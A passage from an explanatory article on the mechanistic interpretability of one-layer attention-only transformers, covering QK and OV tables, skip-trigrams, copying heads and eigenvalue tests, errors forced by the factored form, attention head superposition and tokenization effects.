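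$$\cos\big(\alpha\,(i-1-j)\big)$$

which is largest when $j = i-1$.

A single pair is not enough, because a cosine repeats. If $\alpha$ is 1 radian, the previous token gets a score of 1 and the tokens on either side of it get 0.54, but the token six places further back gets 0.96. Adding a second, slower pair with $\alpha = 0.1$ brings these scores to 2, 1.54 and 1.79, which widens the gap between the previous token and the distant one from 0.04 to 0.21. A head with vectors of length 64 has room for 32 pairs, and larger weights widen the gaps further until softmax puts nearly all the attention on the previous token. Building such a head by hand, with queries and keys of length 4, is one of the exercises that accompany the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research.

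Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models tend to learn a few heads that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current or the previous token. If a head always attended to the previous token, its QK table would not help explain where it attends, but its OV table could still be read as a list of the tokens that tend to come two places after each token, whatever lies in between. Such a head could learn that "as" often comes two places after "as" from phrases like "as tall as" and "as cold as".

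Many transformers add the position vector to the residual stream, so position also reaches the OV circuit and the direct path. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out this case for a one-head model trained to output the largest of four numbers. They add the average position vector to every token's embedding, so the main tables still relate tokens to tokens, and they put the differences between positions in separate terms for the QK and OV circuits. Removing the positional term from the QK circuit left the average accuracy of their 151 trained models at 99.9 percent. This is expected because order doesn't matter in the task, so it gives little reason to ignore position in ordinary text.

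### Why the tables are hard to read

The most obvious problem is the tables' size, which is more of a problem for people than for computers. A person reading one entry per second would need about 79 years to read a single OV table. A program can keep the factors separate and never build the full table. To find how attending to "lambda" changes every output token's logit, it computes a value vector of length 64 and multiplies it by the 50,000-by-64 matrix $W_U W_O$, which takes 3.2 million multiplications.

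Elhage and colleagues compare the model to a compressed version of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. Multiplying out the weights recovers the model's rules, but there are billions of them.

Elhage and colleagues also warn that QK scores for different destination tokens are not comparable. Softmax runs separately for each destination, so adding 10 to every entry in the row of `$\` wouldn't change the attention weights but could move the whole row to the top of a list sorted by score. Subtracting each row's average removes such constants but doesn't solve the problem. A source token that scores 4 above the average gets most of the attention in a short text whose other tokens are near the average, but less than 2 percent if another token scores 8 above. So a score's meaning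 depends on which tokens tend to appear together, and they saw no clearly right way to normalize it.

OV entries are easier to compare. As with the bigram table, subtracting each column's average doesn't change the model's predictions. Each entry is then the change in a token's logit, relative to the average token, when the attention weight is 1.

Heads can also substitute for one another, like correlated variables in a regression. Suppose two heads both put 71 percent of their attention on "lambda" after `$\`. Their OV entries for "lambda" could be 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2, and together the heads would add 2.13 to the logit in every case. The predictions are identical, so the data do not favor one split over another. Someone who looked only at a head with an entry of 0 would miss a skip-trigram that the model implements.

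Even a single head can hide a fact in this way, as an example from Wong demonstrates. The model has to complete two-token sentences about three people. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and lives there. The head divides its attention equally between the two tokens, and these are its OV entries, with source tokens on the left:

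| Source token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born_in", averaging the two rows gives 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, so the model predicts Singapore. For "Colin born_in", the averages are 2 and 1, so it predicts Malaysia. All six predictions are correct, even though the entries for "Astrid" are zero, so no skip-trigram links Astrid to either country. The predictions for Astrid are defaults that come from "born_in" and "lives_in" alone, and the entries for Bernard and Colin are large enough to override those defaults where necessary. If a layer has more capacity than the facts require, infinitely many sets of tables give the same predictions, and Wong expects many of them to be very hard to interpret.

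Wong also trained very small attention layers, with widths of at most 6, on random databases of up to 200 such facts. Adding dimensions to the value vectors generally improved recall more than adding the same number to the queries and keys, which suggests that the OV tables store most of the information. But these QK tables only had to select between two tokens, a much simpler task than selecting among the tokens in a text of 2,048.

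Heads in large models also overlap. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, a linear combination of a few other heads' activations can often reproduce a given head's keys, queries and values. This doesn't prove that the heads have the same function, since heads in the same layer would overlap somewhat just from reading the same residual stream.

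Kamath and colleagues changed the prediction in the Aunt Sally text by intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. They hypothesize that heads in later layers compensate when an earlier head stops attending. A one-layer model has no later layers, so its heads can share a function but cannot compensate for one another while the model runs.

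### A giant regression, or a large database

Elhage and colleagues wrote that they understood one-layer attention-only models in the way that one can understand a giant linear regression by looking at its weights, or a large database by knowing what it means to query it. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, and every parameter has a meaning in terms of tokens, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind without some way to summarize them. The comparison with regression did not surprise them, because an ordinary one-layer neural network is a generalized linear model, and they regarded a single attention layer as mostly one too.

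Gross and colleagues measure this kind of understanding by how much an explanation shortens a proof that the model works. Their model takes four numbers as input and has 16.8 million possible inputs. Running it on all of them takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and establishes the exact accuracy, 99.9 percent on average. A proof that splits the model into the direct path, the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and checks each by brute force, takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 95 percent.

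Proofs that also used a summary of the tables, in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, reduced the number of operations by about another factor of 16, but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70 percent. The models' actual accuracy was unchanged, but the summary left small irregularities in the weights unexplained, so the proofs had to allow for their worst possible combined effect.

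## Inspecting trained one-layer models: copying and other patterns

Elhage and colleagues searched the QK and OV tables of trained one-layer models for the largest entries. They fixed a head and a source token, such as "lambda", then took the highest-scoring destination tokens from that token's column in the QK table and the highest-scoring out tokens from its column in the OV table. Any of these destination tokens followed by any of these out tokens completes a skip-trigram.

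Here are five of the skip-trigrams they discuss:

| Source | Destination | Out | Where the pattern occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| lambda | `$\` | lambda | a Greek letter in a LaTeX formula |
| nbsp | `>&` | nbsp | `&nbsp;`, the code for a non-breaking space on a web page |
| " Ralph" | R | alph | a name that splits into two tokens when no space precedes it |
| keep | in | mind | a set phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament |

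The entries for "lambda" and "nbsp" repeat the source token, and the one for "Ralph" completes a second copy of the name. The other two link different words. Some entries, such as the one for "Israel", make no sense without outside knowledge. For these, Elhage and colleagues suggest typing the three tokens into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

### Copying heads

Most heads in the one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, its OV table raises the score of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones.

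Some spillover to other tokens is unavoidable, because a head's OV table has rank at most 64, while a table that raised every token's own score and changed nothing else would have rank 50,000. Each entry in the OV table is the dot product of two vectors of length 64, one for the source token and one for the out token. If each token's two vectors were aligned with each other but pointed in a random direction, and every token raised its own score by 1, then a token would typically change another token's score by about 0.12 in either direction. The largest change among 50,000 tokens would be about 0.5. Training can direct the spillover to related words, where it does little harm or even helps, since a text that mentions something "large" may well go on to mention something "huge".

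The QK table restricts copying by directing attention to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. The QK entry for `$\` and "lambda" is high because "lambda" often follows `$\`, so this part of the table resembles a bigram table. A copying head therefore raises the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text and also fit after the current token.

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) gives the example text "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". The QK table links "Doctor" to common surnames, so the head attends to "Smith", and the OV table makes "Smith" more likely as the next word. If the text had been about Doctor Jones, the same head could have made "Jones" more likely.

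Elhage and colleagues call this a very primitive form of in-context learning, in which a model's predictions adapt to the text it is reading while its weights stay fixed. A bigram table gives the same scores after `$\` in every document. With a copying head, "lambda" becomes more likely after `$\` in a paper that uses λ, and "sigma" in one that uses σ. The model has in effect picked up which symbols the paper uses, but not how it uses them. If both symbols appear, the head raises the scores of both after `$\`, even if one of them always follows a different token.

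Quanta Magazine illustrates the limits of this method with an invented surname, "Gigamuru", but slightly overstates them in saying that a one-layer model can't copy the name because it never saw it in training. The tokenizer would split the name into familiar pieces, and the OV table could make any piece that the head attended to more likely. The difficulty is on the QK side, because training has given the head no strong link from "Doctor" to the name's first piece. A two-layer model can get around this by finding the previous "Doctor" and copying whatever came after it.

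### Heads that attend by position

The few heads that attend mainly by position can supply context that the direct path lacks. For example, after "the United States of", the direct path depends only on "of", which hundreds of words can follow. A head that attends to the previous token, "States", can raise the logit for "America".

A head can be both positional and copying, since being positional concerns its QK side and copying concerns its OV table. A previous-token head that copied would make the model more likely to predict the word before the current one. That would help with phrases such as "again and again" or "step by step", but it would be a poor guess after most other words.

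Both properties reappear in deeper models. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the one two places back. Several second-layer heads, called induction heads, use its output to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, then copy that token with OV tables much like those of a one-layer copying head. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many such heads. This is their paper's best evidence that the patterns in one-layer models are also components of larger ones, though induction heads combine the two properties in a way that a single layer does not allow.

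### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

Nobody can check billions of entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify a copying head. They used eigenvalues. If $M$ is a head's OV table, an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

$$M v = \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a weighted combination of source tokens, and $Mv$ is the change in logits when the head attends to the tokens in that combination. If $\lambda$ is positive, the combination raises its own logits. A combination might cover all plural words, all tokens that begin with a certain letter, or the different spellings of one word, with and without a capital or a leading space. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposing groups, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, words in either group tend to raise the logits of their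 own group and lower those of the other.

The table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ has 50,000 rows and columns but at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. For any two matrices whose products in both orders exist, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so those of the table can be computed from $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64. Elhage and colleagues also applied this shortcut in their software to a norm, a measure of a matrix's size, for which it is invalid. They later corrected the one diagram this affected, which concerned a two-layer model.

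A simple ratio summarizes the eigenvalues of a head:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The ratio is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give 3/5, or 0.6. Some eigenvalues can be complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. Their magnitudes still count in the denominator, so they pull the ratio toward zero.

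A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues compared their heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparison is not exact because an OV table is a product of several matrices, but the eigenvalues of untrained OV tables followed much the same distribution. For a 64-by-64 Ginibre matrix, the ratio is centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a clearly positive ratio is very unlikely to arise by chance.

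By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a trained one-layer model copy significantly. Elhage and colleagues came to the same view by reading the largest entries by hand.

The measure has since become a standard test for copying heads in larger models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes it this way and notes that several heads in such models have copying OV tables. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of models that answer questions from retrieved documents and sometimes get them wrong, estimates the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the trace, the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Its stated reason is that computing eigenvalues for large models takes a lot of computation. The 64-by-64 shortcut avoids most of that computation, and the trace alone discards useful information, since a trace of 5 can come from eigenvalues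 of 3 and 2 or from 100 and −95.

### A positive eigenvalue without copying

Every copying table has positive eigenvalues, but a table with positive eigenvalues need not copy every token. Suppose that a vocabulary consists of only "tea" and "coffee", and that a head has these OV entries, with source tokens on the left:

| Source token | tea | coffee |
|---|---|---|
| tea | −1 | 1 |
| coffee | −3 | 3 |

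Attending to "coffee" raises "coffee", as copying should, but attending to "tea" also raises "coffee" and lowers "tea". The head favors "coffee" whichever token it attends to, yet its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so its ratio is 1, the highest possible value.

The mismatch arises because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. If they were, the table would be symmetric, and a symmetric table without negative eigenvalues can't have a negative number on its diagonal. Nothing in training makes OV tables symmetric. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe positive eigenvalues as a sign that a table copies "on average", and treat them as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

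The diagonal gives a more direct check, because each entry on it is the effect of one token on its own score. In the example, the diagonal entries are −1 for "tea" and 3 for "coffee", so "tea" lowers its own score. The diagonal entries of any square matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues, which here is 2. A positive ratio therefore guarantees a positive average on the diagonal, but it doesn't show whether nearly all tokens raise their own scores or a few do so very strongly.

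In the trained models, the diagonal entries are heavily skewed toward positive values. Another possible check is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least ranks among the few tokens whose logits it raises most, which allows for variants such as a capitalized form. All these checks indicated copying, although Elhage and colleagues doubted that any of them fully captured what it means for a head mainly to copy. Part of the difficulty is that a head can copy features of a word rather than the token itself. In slightly larger models, the researchers often found heads that copied some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb endings.

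The diagonal can also reveal the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, and tests whether the diagonal entries are the most negative in their columns, as expected if the head lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to. The embeddings first pass through the model's first MLP, since the head's input at that layer is no longer the raw embeddings. The study then checks the table against ordinary web text. In 78 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the 10 whose scores the head lowered most. This is good evidence that a token-by-token table can predict what a head does in a full model, at least for this head. Elhage and colleagues compared their one-layer tables with other summaries of the same weights, and such a comparison can't provide this kind of evidence.

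### Speech and quotation marks in a one-layer story model

A later study found very clean skip-trigrams in a one-layer model of a different design. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a width of 1,024 and eight heads, and it does have an MLP, though of an unusual kind. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, entry by entry:

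$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Each output is therefore a sum over pairs of inputs, and one can read from the weights how any two inputs interact. Let $Q_C$ be the symmetric matrix that gives the MLP's effect on the logit of token $C$. If the current token is $B$ and head $h$ puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on an earlier token $A$, the two tokens jointly add

$$2\alpha\,\big(W_{OV}^h e_A\big)^T Q_C\, e_B$$

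to that logit. In an attention-only model, one table relates $A$ to $B$ and another relates $A$ to $C$. The bilinear MLP adds a weight for all three tokens together.

Pearce and colleagues looked at the weights for predicting a quotation mark. In one head, 99 of the top 100 weights corresponded to a verb of speech followed by a comma or colon. The strongest was "saying" with a comma, at 3.79, while "said" scored 3.20 with a comma and 3.18 with a colon. After "she said," for example, these skip-trigrams make an opening quotation mark more likely.

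Several other heads help close quotations, especially one whose strongest weights combine an earlier quotation mark with punctuation. An earlier quotation mark scores 18.67 with a comma and 15.27 with an exclamation mark. The same head also gives 8.12 to an earlier quotation mark followed by the word "say". Pearce and colleagues note that this pattern instead encourages a new quotation after an earlier one. The tokenizer uses the same token for opening and closing marks, so an earlier mark alone doesn't show whether a quotation is still open.

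The figure of 99 in 100 is high, but it covers only one head and one out token that Pearce and colleagues chose to examine. It also comes from a ranking of interactions through the MLP that leaves out attention, which determines how often those interactions occur. The text is unusually favorable too. Children's stories are full of dialogue in a few standard forms, and the tokenizer lowercases every word and makes every punctuation mark a separate token, so the pattern isn't split across many variants.

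In the same model, the MLP seems partly to correct skip-trigrams. Pearce and colleagues decomposed its effect on the prediction of "swim" into eigenvectors and found a strong negative one that lowered the prediction when the context contained related words. They found similar negative components for other out tokens. They hypothesize that these components cancel predictions that attention has already added to the residual stream, so that the MLP can make better ones using more of the context. If so, when a model has an MLP, a skip-trigram that is plain in a head's OV table can affect the final prediction much less than the table suggests.

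### From large entries to lower loss

Elhage and colleagues picked interesting source tokens for their main examples, a selection they call a curated tour. They also published lists of the largest entries in several models without such selection, so it is unlikely that copying is common only in the examples. But these lists rank entries by size, which is a poor guide to importance, as the entry for "utions" after "IN" showed in the model of Turner and colleagues. A large OV entry can likewise have little effect if the head rarely attends to its source token.

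The complete tables reproduce the model's loss exactly, since they are the model's own weights multiplied out. But Elhage and colleagues do not report how much the loss would rise if one kept only the copying, or only the entries a person can explain. That measurement would show how much the recognizable patterns matter.

For a two-layer model, they measured the contribution of whole groups of paths. They froze the attention patterns and replaced every head's output with zeros, so only the direct path reached the logits. They then restored progressively longer paths in further runs and used each drop in loss to measure what the newly restored paths contributed. In a one-layer model, comparing the zeroed run with a normal run would be enough to measure the heads' total contribution, though the result would be too high. Training fits the direct path to work alongside the heads, so on its own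 it would probably do worse than a zero-layer model trained from scratch. The total would also not separate copying from the heads' other effects.

Gross and colleagues compared the sizes of these parts in their one-head model that outputs the largest of four numbers. Typical differences within its main OV table are about 20 times as large as the direct path's values, and the positional part of the OV circuit matters even less than the direct path. The task is to find a number and copy it, so the direct path contributes almost nothing. In ordinary text, the current token alone often narrows down the next one considerably, so copying should account for a smaller share of the prediction.

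## Errors forced by the factored form, and the effects of tokenization

Some large entries in the one-layer models' tables combine into phrases that hardly anyone would write. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams bugs, and trace them to the way a head stores its rules. A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but no table in the model has an entry for all three. Instead, the head multiplies one number for the source and destination tokens by another for the source and out tokens:

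$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Here $a$ is the source token, $b$ the destination token and $c$ the out token. The attention weight gives $f_1$ and the OV entry gives $f_2$. Neither factor depends on both $b$ and $c$, so the head cannot store which out token belongs with which destination.

### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

If "keep" appeared earlier, "mind" is a good guess after "in", and "bay" is a good guess after "at". Suppose that a head puts half of its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and that the OV entries of "keep" for "mind" and "bay" are both 3. The head then adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to each of four logits:

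| Destination token | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| in | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| at | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Two of these additions are useful, and the other two favor "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

The head changes the gap between "mind" and "bay" by the attention weight times the difference between their OV entries. Attention weights are never negative, so no choice of numbers lets the head favor "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". For example, with attention weights of 0.8 from "in" and 0.2 from "at", and OV entries of 3 for "mind" and 1 for "bay", the head adds 2.4 to "mind" and 0.8 to "bay" after "in", and 0.6 and 0.2 after "at". It therefore favors "mind" after both words.

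Elhage and colleagues give two more examples. One involves QCanvas, a class in the programming toolkit Qt that works with pixmaps (images stored as grids of pixels). The other is "Lloyd … Catherine", which probably comes from the name of the actress Catherine Lloyd Burns. They chose the examples partly for interest, but report that such errors are very common in the tables. Nothing in the weights distinguishes an error from a useful rule, so a reader has to know English, or Qt, to tell them apart.

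### How many heads the correct table needs

A second head can remove the error. One head puts half of its attention on "keep" when the current token is "in" and none when it is "at", with an OV entry of 3 for "mind" and 0 for "bay". The other head does the same with "in" and "at" swapped, and "mind" and "bay" swapped. Together they add 1.5 to the logits for "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and nothing to those for "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

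The general rule follows from adding up the heads. For one source token, with the attention weights held fixed, $H$ heads change the logit of out token $c$ after destination $b$ by

$$\Delta_{bc} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_b\, o^h_c$$

where $\alpha^h_b$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source token from $b$, and $o^h_c$ is its OV entry for $c$. Each head contributes a table of rank 1, so the sum has rank at most $H$. The table with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere has rank 2, which is why one head fails and two succeed.

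A layer with 12 heads could therefore give "keep" a table of rank 12. But the same heads also serve roughly 50,000 other source tokens, and a head devoted to separating "in mind" from "at bay" has less capacity for everything else. Elhage and colleagues think that tolerating the errors is probably better for the model overall.

### How the direct path hides the error

The direct path already scores every next token based on the current one, and "bay" rarely follows "in". Suppose that without the head, "mind" has a 1 percent probability after "in", and "bay" has 0.01 percent. Adding 1.5 to both logits multiplies their odds by about 4.5, which raises the probabilities to 4.3 percent and 0.04 percent. The mistaken increase for "bay" raises the surprisal of every other next word by only about 0.0003 nats.

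The error increases the loss more when the wrong combination is also a normal phrase. With "baseball" as the source token, a head that raises "run" after "home" and "base" after "first" must also raise "base" after "home" and "run" after "first". If this raises the probability of "base" after "home" from 2 percent to about 8 percent, the surprisal of every other next word increases by nearly 0.07 nats, about 200 times as much as in the "bay" example. Training could compensate by lowering the direct path's score for "base" after "home", but the direct path does not depend on "baseball", so the correction would apply in every text, including those about the military.

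In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left open how much loss these errors add, and whether they persist in larger models. Nobody appears to have published a measurement since. *Understanding neurons*, part of a list of open problems in interpretability, asks whether adding an MLP to a one-layer model fixes the errors, and if so, how. An MLP could in principle, because it receives the current token's embedding together with what the heads have added. The bilinear MLP in the story model of Pearce and colleagues has a weight for each combination of source, destination and out token, which a single head lacks. They found that this MLP seems to correct some of attention's predictions, which is consistent with an MLP fixing the errors, but they did not measure errors like "in bay".

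### Toy models with more skip-trigrams than heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan tested what training does when a layer has too few heads to separate its skip-trigrams. They trained small one-layer transformers with trivial embeddings and unembeddings on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. They focused on sets of skip-trigrams that share a source token but need a different out token for each destination, such as those with source "keep" and destinations "in" and "at". They call such a set OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit receives the source token but not the destination. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the trained models spread each one over at least two heads. They named this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more features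 than they have neurons.

Here is one way that two heads can handle three skip-trigrams. The source token is A, and destinations B1, B2 and B3 should lead to C1, C2 and C3. The OV entries of A are 4, −4 and 2 in one head, and −4, 4 and 2 in the other. From B1 only the first head attends to A, from B2 only the second does, and from B3 both do, each with full attention:

| Destination token | C1 | C2 | C3 |
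|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| B2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The correct token scores highest in every row. The third row is the sum of the other two, so the table has rank 2, as the rule requires. C3 still gets an unwanted score of 2 after B1 and after B2, and neither head alone would predict C3 after B3.

*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from a 2023 training program for AI safety researchers, trained a four-head model on five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, using sequences of 11 tokens. It counted a skip-trigram as stored in one head if the model still ranked its out token highest with any combination of the other heads zeroed. Four of the five passed this test, and the fifth depended on all four heads.

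The researchers then trained an eight-head layer to reproduce the original layer's output. They gave it gates that could block a head from moving information between two positions, and penalized it for using several heads on the same pair of positions. In the new layer, each skip-trigram had its own head. But eight heads are more than enough for five skip-trigrams, and the researchers did not thoroughly compare the new layer with an ordinary eight-head layer, so it is unclear how much the gates helped.

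A much more economical solution had already appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), where Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah report that two heads can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss. Applied to "keep", it works like this:

- One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if "keep" were present. It adds 1.5 to "mind" after "in" and 1.5 to "bay" after "at".
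- The other head attends to "keep" if it is present and otherwise to the current token. At "keep" it adds nothing. At the current token it subtracts whatever the first head adds.

The two heads cancel when "keep" is not in the text. When "keep" is present, only the first head's prediction remains, and neither "in bay" nor "at mind" gets any increase.

The same two heads could serve dozens of destinations without breaking the rank rule, because the rule applies to what the source token itself adds, which in this case is nothing. "Keep" works by drawing attention away from the current token, and the rule leaves that out because it holds attention fixed. The rank of each head's OV table, which is 64 in the models of Elhage and colleagues, now limits the number of destinations. In a model with a direct path, one head would be enough, because the direct path could make the prediction that the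 head cancels.

Trained models divided the work less neatly, with each head taking a subset of the skip-trigrams. Even so, the discovery made Conerly, Jermyn and Olah doubt that "superposition" was the right word for the earlier result. The May experiment had shown that heads work together, but it was poor evidence that a layer stores more than its heads have room for, because two heads can solve the task exactly.

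In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) kept the destination token fixed and made the answer depend on two source tokens. In their main task, the last token is always 0, exactly two earlier tokens are numbers from 1 to 4, and the rest are noise. Each of the ten unordered pairs has its own answer, so no single source token determines the answer.

A two-head model with vectors of length 5 solved the task perfectly. One head attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head uses the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2, so together the heads always attend to both numbers in the text. Each head raises the answers for pairs that include the number it attends to, except pairs with a number earlier in its order. With a 3 and a 4 in the text, one head raises the answers for 3 with 1, 3 and 4, and the other raises those for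 4 with 2, 3 and 4. The pair 3 and 4 is the only one whose answer both heads raise.

Greenspan and Wynroe point out that one head can also solve the task if its vectors have a length of at least 4. For example, the head can divide its attention equally between the two numbers, with each number's OV entries set to 2 for mixed pairs containing it and 3 for the pair that repeats it. For the inputs 3 and 4, the correct pair then scores 2 and every other pair scores at most 1.5. The task therefore doesn't require the two-head arrangement, which is a result of training.

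Jermyn, Olah and Conerly later built a clearer case of superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated five artificial heads with random OV weights and attention patterns, then trained a model to merge them into two while reproducing their combined output after a step that sets negative values to zero. The model arranged the five heads in a regular geometric pattern, much as small networks arrange features when they pack many into few dimensions. This generally happened only when most of the OV weights were zero. The model was given the five attention patterns, so the experiment did not test whether a QK circuit could produce the mixed ones.

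### Shared work among the heads of larger models

If heads share skip-trigrams, an error in one head's table may not appear in the model's output, because another head can cancel it. Researchers have since looked for such sharing in models trained on less artificial data. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose second layer copies answers by skip-trigram. That layer has to handle 12,800 classes with eight heads, whose vectors have length 8. Average attention to the correct token levels off at about 0.8, and the heads' combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. The paper treats both findings as preliminary evidence that the heads share the work.

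In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which moved one kind of information using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the first version's accuracy, and its features attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. In a separate experiment, they trained a much wider attention layer to imitate an existing one and found individual heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams, though the results were messy.

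Estimates of how common sharing across heads is depend heavily on the test. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of narrow units, only a few of which are active at once. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer. They report that about a quarter of the units correspond to several original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" from earlier uses of the word, drew almost equally on two heads.

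Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components. In the layer they examined, they found no query or key component confined to one head. They consider this weak evidence that components act across heads, since a component can have some weight in a head without having much effect there. As stronger evidence, they removed one query component, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Other components were more local, such as one that responds to verbs like "is" and "seems" and had most of its weight in two heads.

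These results don't show how often work shared across heads corrects a skip-trigram error, but they mean a reader should add up all the heads' contributions before calling an entry a bug.

### Tokens that split words

Other skip-trigrams are useful rules that look odd because of the tokenizer. Some involve names like "Ralph", which splits into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. Words rarely appear without a space before them, so the vocabulary often has no single token for that form of a less common word.

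Ordinary copying fails when a name appears first as the single token " Ralph" and later as "R" followed by "alph", because the token to predict, "alph", may not have appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in this problem. From "R", such a head attends to " Ralph", and the OV entry for " Ralph" raises the logit of "alph". They compare this behavior with the induction heads of two-layer models. A one-layer model can imitate an induction head in this case because the single token " Ralph" identifies both the beginning of the name and its continuation, but its weights must store the connection separately for each name.

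The factored form may explain the specialization. A head that both copies " Ralph" after " Uncle" and completes the name after "R" must also raise "alph" after " Uncle" and " Ralph" after "R". Using a separate head for each task avoids both errors. The same problem could arise if "Lloyd" splits into "L" and "loyd", and "Catherine" into "C" and "atherine". A head that completes both names after an earlier " Lloyd" would then also favor "Cloyd" and "Latherine".

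Splitting a word can also make it easier to predict. "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, could appear almost anywhere in an article about Israel. Once the text reaches the token "K", far fewer continuations are possible, and an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" a strong candidate. The split turns a loose association between two words into the skip-trigram "Israel … K → nes", which applies specifically to the token after "K".

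Whitespace and punctuation have similar effects. Many tokenizers merge a run of spaces into one token, so eight spaces and four spaces are different tokens. In languages such as Python, where indentation marks which lines belong together, the current token can therefore indicate how deeply nested the next line is. If "for" appears earlier in the program, a head could make "break", which exits a loop, more likely after an eight-space token but not after an unindented line break. If each space were a separate token, the last one would be the same token at every depth.

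The tokenizer used by Elhage and colleagues separates a LaTeX backslash from the letters after it, so the next token must begin a command or another escape sequence. The direct path can therefore raise all the common commands after `$\`, and the heads can select among them using earlier symbols in the text. If `\lambda` were a single token, the model would have to predict it directly after the dollar sign, where ordinary letters and digits are also likely.

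Variants of a word further multiply the entries. The token tables have separate rows and columns for "it", " it", "It" and " It", although the four usually call for similar predictions. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, a single key component responds to "it" with or without a capital or a leading space. It works with the query component for verbs such as "is" and "seems", so one pair of components covers what would take many separate entries in a token-by-token QK table.

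## Proofs and a counterexample: one layer computes more than skip-trigrams

The two-head solution for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" works because "keep" draws attention away from the current token. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, based a general objection on this kind of effect. Elhage and colleagues had written that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models whose tables can be read directly from the weights. Shlegeris accepted the part about bigrams but argued that the part about skip-trigrams is false as a mathematical claim, because one attention layer can compute functions that no set of skip-trigrams can.

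### Competition for attention

Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, one strongly attended token can weaken all of the head's other skip-trigrams. In the invented LaTeX example, "lambda" scored 2 from the current token `$\`, the three other positions scored 0, and "lambda" got 71 percent of the attention. If one of those other positions scores 4 instead, the attention on "lambda" falls to

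$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^4 + 1 + 1} = \frac{7.39}{63.99} \approx 0.12$$

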